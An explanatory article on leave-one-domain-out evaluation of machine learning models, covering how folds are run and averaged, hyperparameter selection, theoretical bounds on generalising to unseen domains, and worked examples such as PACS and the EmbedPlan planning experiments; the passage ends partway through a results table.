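# Leave-one-domain-out evaluation of machine learning

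## What leave-one-domain-out evaluation is and how it is run

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation (LODO) estimates how well a machine-learning model will do on data from a new source. A hospital, for example, may need to know whether a diagnostic system trained on other hospitals' scans will work on its own patients' scans. To imitate this situation with existing data, a researcher sets one source aside, trains a model on the others, tests it on the one set aside, and repeats this until every source has served as the test.

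The usual way of testing a model does not show how well it will work on data from a new source. A researcher pools all the data, shuffles them, trains on most and tests on the rest. This is called a within-distribution split, because the training and test examples come from the same sources. A model can do well on such a test by relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training sources but not in a new one. Its accuracy can then drop sharply on the new source. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros with a classifier that detects people in images. After training on the Caltech101 collection, it reached 99.6% accuracy on that collection and 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

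### Domains and domain generalisation

A domain is a set of data from one source, such as a dataset, a hospital or an image style, whose distribution differs from those of the other domains. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, so two domains may differ in the distribution of inputs, the frequency of each label, or the relationship between inputs and labels.

The researcher decides what counts as a domain. In one speech dataset that Zhou and colleagues list, each of 1,888 speakers is a domain. *DR-Mamba* (2026), a paper on separating ink from background in scanned documents, treats each year of a benchmark as a domain because the years differ in how the pages were damaged and scanned. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) defines domains in two ways. One test holds out a whole collection of phone-sensor recordings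 at a time, and the other holds out a position on the body (shin, thigh, upper arm or waist). A good score on the second test is evidence about performance on new phone positions but little evidence about performance on new collections, which may differ in many other ways.

Domain generalisation is the problem of learning from several domains to predict well on a new domain without any data from it. Gilles Blanchard and colleagues first stated it formally in 2011. They wanted to sort the cells in patients' blood samples automatically, but the data differed from patient to patient, and collecting fresh training data for each new patient was impractical. The simplest approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method of pooling all the domains and minimising the average error. Many specialised algorithms try to do better, and LODO is the usual way of comparing them.

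### The procedure

Suppose there are K domains, D₁ to D_K. The researcher then proceeds as follows.

1. Pick one domain, Dᵢ, and remove all of its data.
2. Divide each remaining domain into a training part and a smaller validation part. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for instance, reserves 20% of each for validation.
3. Train on the training parts, and use the validation parts to choose the settings and the stopping point.
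4. Score the finished model on Dᵢ.
5. Discard the model, put Dᵢ back, and start again from nothing with the next domain held out.

One such round is a fold. K domains give K folds, and therefore K separately trained models. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, writes the result of a fold as

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained on every domain except Dᵢ, and the metric is whatever suits the task, such as accuracy. Fomin's domains are datasets, in which case the method also goes by the name leave-one-dataset-out. Zhou and colleagues use the name more loosely, for any design that trains on some of the domains and tests on the rest.

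Most of the difficulty is in step 1, because information from the held-out domain can reach the model indirectly. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), on recognising facial muscle movements, rules out using any person, video frame, summary statistic or validation result from the held-out dataset. The phone-sensor study goes further by excluding the held-out domain from pretraining, the broader training that a model often receives before it is trained on the task. Otherwise, information about the held-out domain may reach the model through its pretraining data, which is called pretraining leakage.

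Some training examples also span more than one domain. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) trains a search system on pairs that match a query from one scientific paper with a second paper containing a useful idea from elsewhere. It drops a pair if either half belongs to the held-out domain. This leaves the four folds with unequal amounts of training data, so a poor score might only reflect a smaller training set. To prevent this, it cuts every fold to 5,896 of the 10,503 pairs, the size of the smallest fold. It does not check the domains of the deliberately difficult wrong answers used in training, so some of them may come from the held-out domain.

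### A worked example, and three ways to add up the folds

PACS is a standard image benchmark for domain generalisation. It has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of thing (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four styles, and each style is a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran ERM on it with these results, each the mean of three complete repetitions:

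| Held-out domain | Training domains | Accuracy on the held-out domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Cartoon, photo, sketch | 88.1 |
| Cartoon | Art, photo, sketch | 78.0 |
| Photo | Art, cartoon, sketch | 97.8 |
| Sketch | Art, cartoon, photo | 79.1 |

The headline figure is the average of the folds: (88.1 + 78.0 + 97.8 + 79.1) / 4, which they report as 85.7. Each fold tests a separate model on a different style, so 85.7 is not the score of any single model. The scores for photographs and cartoons differ by almost 20 points. The photograph score may be inflated because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection made up mostly of photographs.

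The worst fold, here 78.0, matters most when failure on one source would be serious. For example, *REVELIO* (2025) estimates a person's mental load from body signals and eye movements, and measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Leaving the target domain out of training lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.09 on a memory task and two video games, but by 0.47 to 0.48 on a driving application. The average loss would be between 0.15 and 0.19, well above the loss on the first three and well below the loss on driving.

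Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose a measure that takes the error rate of the worst fold and adds the gap between the worst and best folds, divided by the number of domains minus two. With the PACS figures, the worst error is 22.0% and the best is 2.2%, so the measure is 22.0 + 19.8/2 = 31.9%, against an average error of about 14%. Their reasoning is that a model whose accuracy varies widely among known domains may do worse still on an unknown one, a risk that an average does not reflect.

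The third option is a pooled score, where the researcher combines the predictions from all the folds and computes the metric once. Fomin needed this because 11 of the 17 datasets in the test contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, and AUC requires both kinds. The pooled AUC was 0.912. However, a pooled AUC ranks the outputs of 17 different classifiers against one another, and those outputs may not share a scale.

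Fold scores can be averaged equally or weighted by dataset size. Fomin's largest dataset has 15,000 prompts and the smallest in the main table has 400, so weighting by size makes the first count 37.5 times as much as the second. In that study the choice made little difference (81.8% weighted, 80.6% unweighted). *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), on how AI systems choose software tools, weights its 49 domains equally but leaves out any with fewer than five candidate tools. In one version of the test only 39 domains remain, so the number of folds an average covers is worth checking.

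### LODO as a test and LODO for model selection

LODO cross-validation is also one way to do model selection, which means using validation results to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate or when to stop. Researchers set the test domain aside, then hold out each remaining domain in turn for validation while training on the others.

Suppose a researcher using PACS holds out sketch as the test domain and wants to choose among 20 settings of the learning rate and similar quantities (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 per algorithm). In the inner loop, the researcher trains three models for each setting: one on cartoon and photo, scored on art; one on art and photo, scored on cartoon; and one on art and cartoon, scored on photo. The researcher picks the setting with the best average score, retrains with it on all three domains, and only then tests the resulting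 model on sketch. The outer loop repeats this process with art, cartoon and photo as the test domain in turn. Each test domain requires 60 models for the inner loop and one for the retraining, so a full pass over PACS requires 244. Choosing settings on a validation part of each training domain, as in step 2 above, requires only 80.

The inner loop takes more computation, but it validates models on domains they were not trained on, as the final test does. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) points out that validating on fresh examples from known domains gives an optimistically biased estimate of performance on unknown ones. However, the inner models train on two domains and the final model trains on three, so settings that suit the inner models may not suit the final one. For ERM on PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.7 with validation parts drawn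 from the training domains and 83.3 with the inner loop. Validating on the training domains also often gave better results in DomainBed, their wider comparison of algorithms.

They also tried oracle selection, which chooses settings using data from the held-out domain. That gave 87.1, but it isn't a fair test, because those data wouldn't be available in real use. All three numbers are averages over the same four outer folds, so a reader who sees "LODO accuracy" in a paper still needs to know how the settings were chosen.

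Hwang and colleagues point out that the K models of the outer loop exist only to evaluate a training algorithm. Once a team has chosen an algorithm, it trains a new model on all K domains and uses that one. A LODO score is therefore an estimate for the algorithm, and the final model never has a LODO test of its own. The final model has one more domain of training data than any of the K models, which will usually help. But if the team compared many algorithms and kept the one with the highest LODO average, that average is probably a little too high.

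### The meta-learning version

Meta-learning trains a system over many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Each task has a support set, which holds a few labelled examples that the learner may adapt to, and a query set, which holds the examples it is then scored on. Meta-training uses the training tasks, and meta-testing measures how well the system learns tasks it has not seen.

In LODO, researchers meta-train on every dataset but one, then meta-test on tasks drawn from the excluded dataset. *Hierarchically Structured Meta-learning* (2019) did this with four image datasets, of birds, textures, aircraft and fungi. Each task had five categories with one labelled picture of each, so guessing would score 20%. MAML, which learns a starting point from which a model can learn a new task with little further training, averaged 32.4% accuracy across the four folds. It averaged 44.8% when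 meta-training included all four datasets and only the test categories were new.

The PACS test allows no adaptation, so when sketches are the held-out domain, the model receives none until scoring starts. In the meta-learning version, the model first gets labelled examples from the held-out dataset, called the support set. It needs these because the categories are usually new as well. A PACS model is trained on the same seven categories it is tested on, but training on bird photographs can't show a model which of five mushrooms has label 3. Adaptation need not change the model's parameters. In *RepICL*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes the support set as part of its input and keeps its parameters fixed. They tested it in three folds, each with one kind of data (text, images or audio) entirely absent from meta-training.

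A score above chance on the excluded dataset is weak evidence that anything carried over from meta-training, because the learner might have reached it using only the labelled examples in the support set. A sensible control is a simple classifier trained from scratch on each support set. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, logistic regression trained this way beat every existing meta-trained system in all 12 settings, and only their own new system beat it.

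### Domain adaptation and fixed held-out sets

Domain adaptation lies between these two. The learner can use unlabelled data from the test domain to adjust itself during training, as a hospital could with a thousand of its own scans that have no diagnoses attached. The resulting score would be a fair estimate for other hospitals in the same position, but not for one that starts using the system without collecting any data. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, use this access to distinguish domain adaptation from domain generalisation, which does not allow it. A domain generalisation experiment can easily use test-domain data by accident, for example by rescaling the held-out images with their own average brightness.

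A test can also hold out whole datasets without rotating them. Meta-Dataset, a benchmark for learning image categories from a few examples, usually works this way. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a set-up with eight datasets for meta-training and five others permanently reserved for testing. This takes one training run, where LODO would need thirteen, and every research group reports results on the same unseen datasets. But the results depend on one fixed split, and they don't show how well a model would perform on any of the eight training datasets if it were held out.

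Rotation removes that dependence on a single choice, but both the training data and the test domain then change from fold to fold. ERM's 79.1 on sketches may be low because sketches are hard to recognise, or because art, cartoons and photographs are poor preparation for them. To help separate these explanations, REVELIO also trains a model on the target domain, as a reference for how hard that domain is.

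LODO also uses only one training set for each test domain, made up of all the other domains. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) varied the training set while keeping the test set fixed. They trained models to recognize Chinese characters on two of three groups of printed fonts, then tested them on handwriting. Swapping one group of fonts for another could reverse which of two algorithms performed better.

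## Why an unseen domain is a harder test, in theory

ERM's average of 85.7% on PACS covers four image styles. Using it to predict performance on a fifth style requires an assumption about how that style relates to the four. The theory of domain generalisation makes such assumptions explicit and explains how a classifier can do well on new examples from familiar domains but badly on a new domain.

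### Domains as draws from a distribution

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011), on sorting blood cells, assumes that the domains have similar distributions. A longer treatment, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), makes "similar" precise with a two-stage sampling model that Jonathan Baxter introduced in 1997. The training domains and the test domain are independent draws from the same distribution over domains, μ, and each domain then yields examples. In the blood-cell application, each patient is a domain, μ describes how patients vary, and the clinic's next patient is another draw from μ.

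Under this assumption a classifier f has an expected error on a new domain:

E(f) = 𝔼_{P∼μ} 𝔼_{(x,y)∼P} [ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The formula averages ℓ over random draws of a domain P and then of an example from P. Blanchard and colleagues' classifier receives the new domain's unlabelled examples as well as the input x, because a pathologist already has the new patient's unsorted cells. The formula omits those unlabelled examples, as most LODO tests do.

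LODO estimates this quantity for an algorithm trained on K − 1 domains rather than all K. Each fold trains on K − 1 independent draws from μ and tests on another, so every fold has the same expected error. The average over the folds has the same expected value, even though the folds share training data. For PACS, the estimate is for an algorithm trained on three styles.

A classifier can have a low expected error and still fail on many domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, still assume that domains are drawn at random, but they require a classifier whose error stays below a threshold on nearly every domain. They compare two classifiers for a yes-or-no task. One has an error of 30% on every domain. The other has no errors on half of the domains and an error of 50%, which is no better than chance, on the rest. Their average errors are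 30% and 25%, so ERM picks the second, and a ranking by LODO average would favour it too.

### When a designer picked the domains

Few benchmarks sample their domains at random. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that benchmark designers should choose domains that differ widely but share enough about each category to make the problem solvable. Choosing domains this way is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it leaves no distribution μ over domains for the average to describe. For example, nobody has specified a population of image styles from which art, cartoon, photo and sketch are a random sample.

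The average error across held-out domains could be too high or too low as an estimate of the error on a new source. A benchmark designer who looks for variety may pick domains that differ from one another more than a typical new source would differ from them, which makes the estimate too high. If the designer wants every domain to be solvable and leaves out sources on which all methods would fail, the estimate is too low.

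The choice of domains can affect the score. For example, the domains in Rotated MNIST are handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. In tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ERM scored between 98.9% and 99.1% on each of the four middle angles, but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75. When a middle angle is held out, the training data include angles on both sides of it. When an end angle is held out, the model has to extrapolate, and it makes three to four times as many errors. Adding more middle angles would therefore raise the reported average of 98.0% without making the model any better at extrapolating.

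The assumption that domains are sampled is more realistic in some applications. For example, a health service that draws 30 of its 300 hospitals at random, and plans to use the model in the other 270, has a real μ. At the opposite extreme, *Rural Readiness* (2026) lets an adversary choose the domains. It proves lower bounds on the number of training examples needed, and these hold even when the classifiers that do well on every training source make no errors on the target. The learner may therefore lack the data to find a classifier that transfers, even when one exists.

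### A bound on the error in a new domain

Random draws give the average a meaning but don't explain what makes a particular new domain hard. The best-known answer comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Take a training domain S, a test domain T and a set H of classifiers that the learner can produce. For every classifier h in H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

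The first term on the right is the error on the training domain. The second, ½ d(S, T), is a divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of inputs from S and some fraction of inputs from T, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. Computing it requires no labels. The third term, λ, is the smallest total error, err_S + err_T, that any single classifier in H achieves on the two domains. It is large when similar inputs have different labels in the two domains, so that no classifier in H does well on both.

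To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h disagrees with h*, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on T. That rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their disagreement rate on S. On S, h and h* can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

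In a within-distribution split, S and T are the same distribution, so the divergence is zero and every classifier has the same true error on both. The test score can then fall below the training score only because the model has fitted chance patterns in a finite sample, a problem that more examples fix. Unlimited data from S would not close a gap between domains, because it would determine err_S(h) exactly but leave the other two terms unchanged.

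A similar term appears in meta-learning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the gap between a meta-learner's training loss and its loss on tasks from a new environment (a new distribution over tasks). Part of the bound shrinks as tasks and examples accumulate. Another part measures the mismatch between the training and new environments. This part is zero when they match, and otherwise more training tasks don't reduce it. Liu also finds that adding tasks only weakly related to the target helps little and can make the bound worse.

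The last two terms in the Ben-David bound can't be calculated in advance. The divergence requires inputs from the new domain and λ requires its labels, and domain generalisation allows neither. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so it can be high even when the classifier transfers well, as the next example shows.

### A shortcut in three sources

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on three sources of equal size. Source A contains only positive examples, source B only negative ones, and source C equal numbers of both. Each source has its own format, such as a typeface or a file header. In every source, an example's content indicates the right label 80% of the time. The learner uses format wherever format predicts the label perfectly, and content otherwise. One-class sources are common in practice, as in Fomin's collection of prompt datasets.

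A random split puts all three formats in both the training and the test data. The learner finds that A's format always means positive and B's always means negative, and uses content for C. It scores 100% on A, 100% on B and 80% on C, an average of about 93%.

LODO gives different results:

| Held-out source | What the learner picks up from the other two | Accuracy on the held-out source (%) |
|---|---|---|
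| A (all positive) | B's format means negative; content for C | 80 |
| B (all negative) | A's format means positive; content for C | 80 |
| C (half and half) | A's format means positive, B's means negative; nothing about content | 50 |

The average is 70%. When A or B is the test source, the training data includes C, so the learner has to use content, which still works on an unfamiliar format. When C is the test source, format alone is enough to predict every training label, so the learner never needs content. It then does no better than chance on C, whose format gives no information about the labels.

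The Ben-David bound is uninformative for this last fold. The training error is 0. One classifier in H could answer "positive" exactly when it sees C's format, and another could always answer "negative". They agree on all of A and B and disagree on all of C, so the divergence term is 1, its maximum. The classifier that the learner finds with all three sources has no errors on A and B and an error of 0.2 on C, so λ is at most 0.2. The bound is therefore between 1 and 1.2, which rules out no error rate. A learner that used content alone would score 80% but have the same divergence term, because the divergence is at its maximum when the formats make the domains easy to tell apart, whether or not the learner relies on format.

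The 70% figure also doesn't quite predict the accuracy of the final model, which trains on A, B and C together. On a fourth source with a new format, the model relies on content and scores 80%. On a fourth source that mixes both classes and uses A's format, it labels everything positive and scores 50%. LODO has no fold that resembles the second case, because no two of the three sources share a format.

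Many domain-generalisation algorithms lower the divergence by matching the distribution of internal features across the source domains, but this can raise λ when the mix of classes differs between domains. In this example, matching A to B would place all the positives on top of all the negatives. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives a medical example in which one hospital sees mostly pneumonia and another mostly enlarged hearts, so matching can align one disease with the other.

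One-class sources cause a second problem, unrelated to shortcuts. Together, the three sources are half positive. With A removed, the training data are a quarter positive, and the test data are entirely positive. Suppose a learner ignores format and combines a content cue that is right 70% of the time with how common each class was in training. When the cue points to "positive", the learner compares 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for positive with 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 for negative, and predicts "negative". It therefore predicts "negative" for everything and scores 0% on A, although the cue is as reliable there as anywhere else. If the cue were right 80% of the time, the comparison would be 0.20 against 0.15, and the learner would follow the cue. Reweighting the training examples so that both classes count equally restores the 70%. A very low score on a one-class fold may therefore come from the change in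 class balance, which is worth checking before blaming a shortcut.

### How precise an average of four folds is

Suppose now that the domains really are random draws. The PACS folds for ERM were 88.1, 78.0, 97.8 and 79.1. Their standard deviation is 9.2 points. Dividing by the square root of the number of folds, √4, gives a standard error of 4.6 for the average. With only four values, the usual 95% interval multiplies this by 3.18, the figure from the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is 85.7 plus or minus about 15 points, or roughly 71% to 100%. (The upper end comes out slightly above 100, a sign that the method is being stretched.)

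More pictures would barely narrow this interval. PACS has about 2,500 pictures per style, so the random choice of test pictures changes a fold's score by less than a point. Quadrupling the number of pictures would halve that error but leave the 9-point spread between styles unchanged. With the same spread, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 40 domains.

Published error bars usually don't measure uncertainty about performance on a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits, and reported the standard error over those repetitions. That standard error estimates how much the result would vary if someone reran the experiment on the same four styles, but not how well a model would do on a fifth style.

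A comparison between two algorithms is more precise than either average, because both are tested on the same domains. The best earlier result on PACS in their comparison, from Asadi and colleagues (2019), averaged 84.5. ERM's lead over it on the four folds was 5.1, −1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 points, a mean of 1.3. The same calculation on these differences gives an interval of plus or minus 4.4, which is far narrower than the plus or minus 15 for the average but still includes zero.

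Even these intervals are rough, because the folds are not independent. Any two PACS folds share two of their three training domains, and the test domain of one is a training domain of the other. If the fold scores have a correlation ρ, the true variance of their average is σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, where σ is the standard deviation of a single fold score. The calculation above estimates σ²(1 − ρ)/K instead. With four folds and a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error would be 1.4 times the calculated one. With a negative correlation, it would be smaller than the calculated one. We can't estimate ρ from one set of four folds, because every pair of folds overlaps in the same way.

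A cruder calculation doesn't need the bell curve. If a fifth domain is one more draw from μ, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of difficulty among the five, so the chance that it is the hardest is about one in five. Even on this most favourable assumption, a team whose worst fold scored 78.0% should expect its model to score lower on a new style about 20% of the time.

### How many training domains a learner needs

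A shortage of domains limits the learner as well as the measurement. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, a paper of 2024, proved a lower bound on how many domains even the best possible algorithm needs. The learner receives E training domains, drawn at random from a distribution over domains, with unlimited examples from each. Its excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier for the mixture of all domains. The capacity of the set of classifiers enters as its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. A number h between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the domains agree about labels. If E is at least V, then for any algorithm there is a distribution over domains on which the expected excess error is at least

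c · min( (V − 1)/(Eh), √((V − 1)/E) )

where c is a fixed constant. To bring the excess error down to ε, the learner therefore needs a number of domains that grows like V/ε² when the domains agree weakly, and like V/(hε) when they agree strongly. In the weak case, halving the error takes four times as many domains.

The proof gives each of a fixed set of inputs a hidden majority label. For each input, every domain independently adopts the majority label with probability (1 + h)/2 and the opposite label otherwise. Unlimited data from a domain show which labels it adopted, but not which labels are the majority across domains, so the learner has to infer each majority label from only E domains. If h is smaller than about 1/√E, the learner often guesses wrong, and each wrong guess adds about h to the error on that input. Choosing h near 1/√E therefore produces an excess error of about 1/√E, so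 reducing the excess error to ε requires on the order of 1/ε² domains.

The factor V depends on a further step in the proof, which counts the information from each domain as if the domain revealed its label at only one input. The E domains must therefore be divided among all the inputs. This is reasonable when each domain covers only a small part of the possible inputs. If every domain covers all the inputs, as in the set-up that Wang and colleagues describe, each input gets all E tosses and the argument no longer gives the factor V. The bound still holds because it concerns the worst distribution over domains, and one can always choose narrow domains.

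Wang and colleagues use the bound to explain why specialised algorithms did no better than ERM in DomainBed, whose seven datasets have three to six domains each. The explanation is plausible, but a worst-case theorem can't establish it for a particular benchmark, which may be much easier than the worst case.

Their experiments are better evidence that the number of domains matters in practice. One used coloured digits, where the link between colour and label varied from domain to domain and colour carried no information in the test domain. A quarter of the labels were randomly flipped, so no classifier could expect to exceed 75% accuracy. ERM reached 67.0% with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192, so most of the improvement came between 4 and 10 domains. Accuracy probably rose because the links between colour and label differ at random, so over many domains they cancel out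 in the pooled data and ERM gains less by using colour. These domains differ in a single number, though, while real hospitals or datasets differ in many ways at once.

Dwork and colleagues replace V with a quantity that takes the domains into account. The domain shattering dimension, d, of a set of classifiers is the size of the largest group of domains where, for every subset of the group, some classifier in the set has low error on that subset and high error on the rest of the group. A learner needs at least about d/(16γ) training domains to fail on no more than a fraction γ of domains. With d = 10 and γ = 5%, that is about 13 training domains.

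The argument again relies on information that the learner can get only from domains it has not seen. Most of the probability goes to one easy domain on which every classifier is right. The remaining 4γ is spread evenly over d special domains. A coin toss chooses one of two versions of each special domain, and no classifier does well on both versions. A learner that has not seen a special domain can only guess its version. If more than half of the special domains are still unseen, the learner will probably fail on at least a quarter of all d, which have a combined probability of γ. So it has to see at least d/2 of them, but n random draws produce a special domain only 4γn times on average. Allowing for luck in the draws, the learner needs at least d/(16γ) domains. Strictly, the result requires adding a few constructed domains like these to the family, and it holds for a somewhat stricter error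 threshold than the one that defines d.

This version is less pessimistic, because d can be very small. If all the domains in the family are close to one another under a Ben-David-style divergence, d is 1 and a single training domain can be enough. Dwork and colleagues also prove that a number of domains proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. The algorithm that achieves this minimises the error on the worst training domain, whereas ERM minimises the average error. But d, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute, so nobody can tell by looking at four image styles whether four are enough.

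Both lower bounds assume plenty of examples from each domain. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives a minimum size for each training domain. It also draws on Zheng and Teng (2026), who found that, under certain conditions, a large enough shift among the training domains brings a model close to one that relies only on relationships that hold in all of them. On this account, once each domain has enough data, adding more domains helps mainly if they differ from the existing ones. Training on ten hospitals with the same scanner and the same kind of patient may help little more than training on one.

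### Why no method can guarantee transfer

All of these results assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and a simple argument shows why they must. Suppose the new domain consists of inputs that appear in none of the training domains. Two possible worlds can then agree on every training example but give each input in the new domain opposite labels. Any training algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier, and each answer that classifier gives in the new domain is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the new domain in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it does no better than chance. More training domains don't help, because the two worlds agree on those as well.

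Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a learner without data from the test domain has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training and test domains. Algorithms differ in the regularity they assume. ERM in effect assumes that whatever predicts the label across the pooled training data will also predict it in the test domain. Feature-matching methods assume that a representation with the same distribution in every domain also has the same relationship to the label in every domain.

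Generalising to a new domain requires an assumption even when unlabelled data from that domain are available. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier in their framework is also the best possible one for almost every individual domain if the distribution of a domain's inputs determines how they are labelled. This assumption is reasonable for blood cells, since experts sort the cells by looking at plots of the unlabelled measurements. Two patients with identical plots and different correct labels would refute the assumption, but no number of past patients who fit it can prove that the next one will.

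In leave-one-domain-out (LODO) evaluation, poor results on a held-out domain are solid evidence that a regularity found in the other domains fails in at least one place. Good results on every fold show that the regularity held in all the domains the researcher had. To extend that finding to a new domain, the researcher has to assume that it resembles the old ones in the relevant way, for instance by being another draw from the same distribution over domains. If a new hospital uses a scanner unlike any in the training data, only labelled scans from that hospital can show whether the assumption holds.

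## Experiments that hold out more and more of the data

A low score on a held-out domain, such as sketch in PACS, may mean that the domain is hard, that the training domains were poor preparation for it, or that the test is harder for some unrelated reason. One way to tell these apart is to keep the learner fixed and change only the split, starting with a random one and holding out progressively larger units until a whole domain is missing from training.

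The choice of split can change a classifier's score a lot, even on toy data. In an example from *Splytters* (2026), a software library for building difficult splits, a classifier trained on a two-class toy dataset scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to be harder.

*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of holding out test data for a model that separates an image into the colours of its surfaces and the light falling on them. The data are frames from a set of scenes. The model's surface colours were scored in decibels on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better. They scored 17.65 when random frames were held out, 17.28 when the later part of each scene was held out, and 16.16 when whole scenes were held out. Testing on later frames is not strict, because the characters, materials and lighting persist throughout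 a scene and the model has already seen most of what it is tested on. The drop from the random split to the whole-scene split corresponds to roughly 40% more squared error.

### One learner under six splits

The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from automated planning, where a program has to predict what each action will do. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot arm stacks blocks. When it picks up block C, the arm is no longer free and C is no longer on the table, but the other blocks stay where they were. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes EmbedPlan, a system that learns such changes from text. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, converts descriptions of the current state and the action into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. A small network learns to predict the embedding of the next state, while the language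 model stays fixed. EmbedPlan then picks the real state whose embedding is closest to the prediction.

The data cover nine planning domains. Each domain has its own rules for what kinds of action exist and what they do. A problem within a domain adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. The nine domains have 67 problems and almost 3 million transitions in total, and each transition consists of a state, an action and the resulting state.

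For each test transition, EmbedPlan ranks 128 candidate states, of which one is the true next state. Hit@5 is the percentage of transitions for which the true state is among the top five, so guessing would score 5/128, or 3.9%. The same learner gave these results under six splits, averaged over the domains:

| Training data | Test data | Source of the 127 wrong candidates | Hit@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
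| 80% of a domain's transitions | The other 20% | The whole domain | 99.7 |
| Some of the best plans for each problem | Other best plans for the same problems | Next states along alternative plans | 51.2 |
| About 80% of a domain's problems | Its other problems | The same problem | 54.6 |
| About 80% of the problems in all nine domains | The other problems | The same problem | 37.2 |
| Eight domains | The ninth | The whole of the ninth domain | 9.2 |
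| One domain | A different one | The whole of the test domain | 6.6 |

With a random split, EmbedPlan is almost perfect. On new problems in a familiar domain, it ranks the true state in the top five about half the time. On a new domain, it scores 9.2% after training on the other eight and 6.6% after training on only one. The test with eight training domains is ordinary LODO, and scores across its nine folds range from 5.2% on Blocksworld to 15.8% on Logistics.

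Training on one domain and testing on another gives 72 combinations, which generally failed. The clear exception was training on Ferry and testing on Logistics, which scored 22.3%. In Ferry a boat carries cars between locations, and in Logistics trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, so the two have similar state descriptions. Training on Logistics and testing on Ferry scored only 7.7%.

Training on all eight other domains, including Ferry, gave 15.8% on Logistics, less than training on Ferry alone. Ferry supplied only about 8% of the transitions in that mixture, so the other seven domains may have outweighed it. Mixing domains also lowered scores when the test domain was one of them. A single model trained on all nine scored 37.2% on new problems, against 54.6% for separate models trained on one domain each.

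### What the scores should be compared with

Holding out more data may not fully explain the falling scores, because the wrong candidates also change from one split to another. The model trained on some plans for a problem and tested on others scored slightly lower than the model tested on entirely new problems. It had seen more of the relevant data, but its wrong candidates were harder to rule out because many differed from the true state in a single fact.

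A baseline that learns nothing shows how much the choice of candidates affects the score. It predicts that the action changes nothing, so it ranks highest the states most similar to the current one. Shlomi and colleagues tested it on Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer, a domain in which a robot clears rock to reach gold. The baseline scored 73.7% when the wrong candidates came from the whole domain, because most of them belonged to other problems with different objects and goals and were easy to rule out. It scored 36.5% when all the candidates came from the same problem.

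The fall from 99.7% to 54.6% therefore reflects both new problems and harder candidates. New problems do seem to reduce performance. EmbedPlan ranked the true state first 95.4% of the time on the random split, compared with 46.9% for the no-change baseline. On new problems, the figures were 21.4% and 3.3%.

For unseen domains, Shlomi and colleagues used a different floor, an untrained copy of the network with random weights. It scored 4.2%, so training on eight other domains added about 5 points. They give no score for the no-change baseline on unseen domains. However, the baseline needs no training, so holding a domain out should not affect it, and the wrong candidates again come from the whole domain. Its scores on the random split are therefore a reasonable estimate:

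| Test domain | No-change baseline, random split (%) | EmbedPlan trained on the other eight domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 49.6 | 9.0 |
| Logistics | 98.2 | 15.8 |
| Goldminer | 73.2 | 6.4 |

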